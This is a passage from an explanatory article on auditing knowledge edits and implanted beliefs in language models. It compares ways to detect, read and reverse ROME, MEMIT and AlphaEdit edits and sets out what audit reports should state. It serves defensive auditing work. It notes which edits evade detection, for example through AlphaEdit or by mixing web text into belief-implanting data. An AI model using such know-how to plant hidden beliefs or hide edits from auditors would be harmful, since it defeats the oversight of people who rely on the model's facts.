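When ordinary text is mixed into the training data, training no longer rewards this bias. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the auditor no longer averaged above two points. In Llama 3.2 1B, even the smaller share of web pages removed the traces, but it also weakened the implanted belief. The belief weakened less in two other small models. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their standard recipe, so a claim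 can be deeply implanted in a large model without the imbalance in the data that makes these traces easy to read. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues did not test ROME or similar edits. These edits should leave fainter traces of this kind, because ROME changes the weights in the way that least disturbs the keys of ordinary text.

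### Reading an edit from the weights

ROME and MEMIT leave a different mark, an oversized signal in a few matrices. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to read the new answer from an edited matrix without knowing the subject or the relation. They made hundreds of single edits and trained one layer of the model so that, with any one of the edited matrices in place, the model would output that edit's new answer. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens. They then tested the model on edits it had not seen.

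To restore the old answer, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

If the edit is unusually strong, it should dominate the largest pieces, and deleting those pieces should remove the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces.

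| Method and model | New answer read from weights | Original output restored | Pieces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99% | 95% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 98% | 80% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% | 10 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 55% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 3% | 64% | 2,162 |

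"Restored" means that the model's next token matched that of the original model. The last column gives the number of pieces that worked best for each row. The researchers found this number by comparing the results with the original model's outputs, so an auditor without that model would have to guess it. For ROME edits to Llama 3, deleting 15 pieces left scores on six language tasks about the same. Deleting 2,162 pieces is a much larger change because it removes over half of those in each edited matrix.

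The method almost always failed to read the new answer from AlphaEdit edits, so an auditor who finds nothing has not ruled out an edit. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights. Every test matrix contained an edit, so the accuracies do not show what the method would report for an unedited one. The method can read a suspect matrix without the original weights, but it was trained on edits of the original model. An auditor without that model would have to train the method on further edits of the suspect model, which may not work as well.

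A simpler test checks only for signs of editing. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 of the largest pieces of a weight matrix and counted how many different continuations the model produced for ordinary text. The average was 2.5 for edited GPT-J matrices and 1.4 for unedited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.8 and 1.4, so it would be harder to tell whether a single matrix had been edited.

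Other detectors start from a list of suspect facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. For each fact, the classifier uses the model's last hidden state and its 1,000 most probable next tokens. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) uses only the ten highest output probabilities, which some public interfaces provide, to detect new facts that someone has placed in the prompt.

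False alarms become a problem when an auditor checks a long list of facts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of unedited facts. If the auditor runs it on 10,000 facts, one of which has been edited, it will produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct warning.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A model may contain useful corrections alongside a harmful edit, and deleting the largest pieces removes the corrections too. The shared mask that Holmov and colleagues trained has the same drawback. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits. Their method keeps the large pieces but multiplies each entry of the pieces' vectors by a learned number between 0 and 1, shrinking the entries that matter most for the chosen facts. It doesn't need the original model's answers, because it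 substitutes those that the edited model gives with the large pieces deleted.

They made 100 edits, reversed 50 and checked whether the other 50 survived. They also tried simply using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back towards the same stand-in answers. These are the results on CounterFact:

| Edits and model | Reversed by shrinking | Others kept | Reversed by re-editing | Others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
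| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96% | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 76% | 84% | 76% | 91% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 82% | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 55% | 59% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 84% | 84% | 81% | 96% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 50% | 57% | 51% | 79% |

"Reversed" means that the most probable next token matched the original model's. This was already true of 21% to 47% of the chosen facts before any reversal. Re-editing kept more of the other edits in every row, but shrinking usually kept more on the zsRE questions, so neither method is clearly better. With Llama 3, both methods left many MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in place.

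The method also requires knowing in advance which facts to reverse. If an auditor uses a detector to find them, the detector's mistakes will carry over into the reversal.

### Which checks need the original model

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Questions about use and resistance | The model's answers, and the fact in question |
| Asking about surprising beliefs | The model's answers |
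| Classifier for edited facts | A list of suspect facts, examples of edits, and output probabilities or internal activity |
| Truth probe | Internal activity, and the fact in question |
| Deleting the largest pieces | The edited weights |
| Reading the new answer from a matrix | The edited weights, and many practice edits |
| Activation differences | Internal activity of both models |
| Subtracting the weights | The weights of both models |

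The comparison model for activation differences can be an earlier version than the exact predecessor. Minder and colleagues did about as well when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model as when they compared it with the chat model before fine-tuning.

The most direct check is to subtract the original matrix W from the suspect matrix W′. The difference, Δ = W′ − W, shows which weights changed and by how much. For a single ROME edit, each row of Δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k, where k is the key of the edited subject and C describes the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying a row by C therefore recovers the direction of k. In principle, an auditor could compare that direction with the keys of many names to find the subject. Computing Δk′ for any other key k′ would show how much the edit changed the matrix's output for that key. Checking whether the final answer changed would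 still require prompting the model.

### What an audit report should state

None of these checks can establish that an edit worked and had no side effects. A report on an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome could instead give the exact questions and how the model had to answer them. Asking the model to choose between "Rome" and "Paris" is a much weaker test than asking it to plan a journey to the tower or defend its answer in an argument. The report should also say who decided which related answers ought to change, and how it counted ambiguous ones.

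It should then describe how the auditor chose the related facts. If 300 facts drawn at random from a collection all survive, the auditor can be 95% confident that the edit damaged no more than about 1% of the collection. The collection of 11,427 facts that Baser and colleagues assembled could still contain more than 100 damaged facts, and the result doesn't apply to facts outside the collection.

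Baser and colleagues' CLaRE maps of overlapping facts could help an auditor choose which facts to test by showing where damage is likely. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship overlapped strongly with 1,257 others. Suppose an edit to it damaged a tenth of these and nothing else. A random sample of 100 facts from the whole collection would miss all the damage about one time in three, while a random sample of 100 from the overlapping facts would miss it about three times in 100,000. The auditor should make the map from the model before the edit or, if only the edited model is available, report that. The sample should also include other facts about the same subject and some random facts, because the map covers only listed facts and has been tested only on edits to MLP layers.

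The auditor should report which weight matrices they examined and whether they compared them with the originals. If they had only the edited model, they should also name the editing methods their detector can recognise. If the detector works for ROME but fails for AlphaEdit, the auditor can report "no sign of a ROME edit in this layer", but not "no edit".

The report should also list the possibilities that the audit did not rule out. If nobody retrained the model on related facts, doing so may still bring back the old answer. If nobody argued with the model, it may abandon the new answer when challenged. If the auditor tested only in English, the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris when asked in French.
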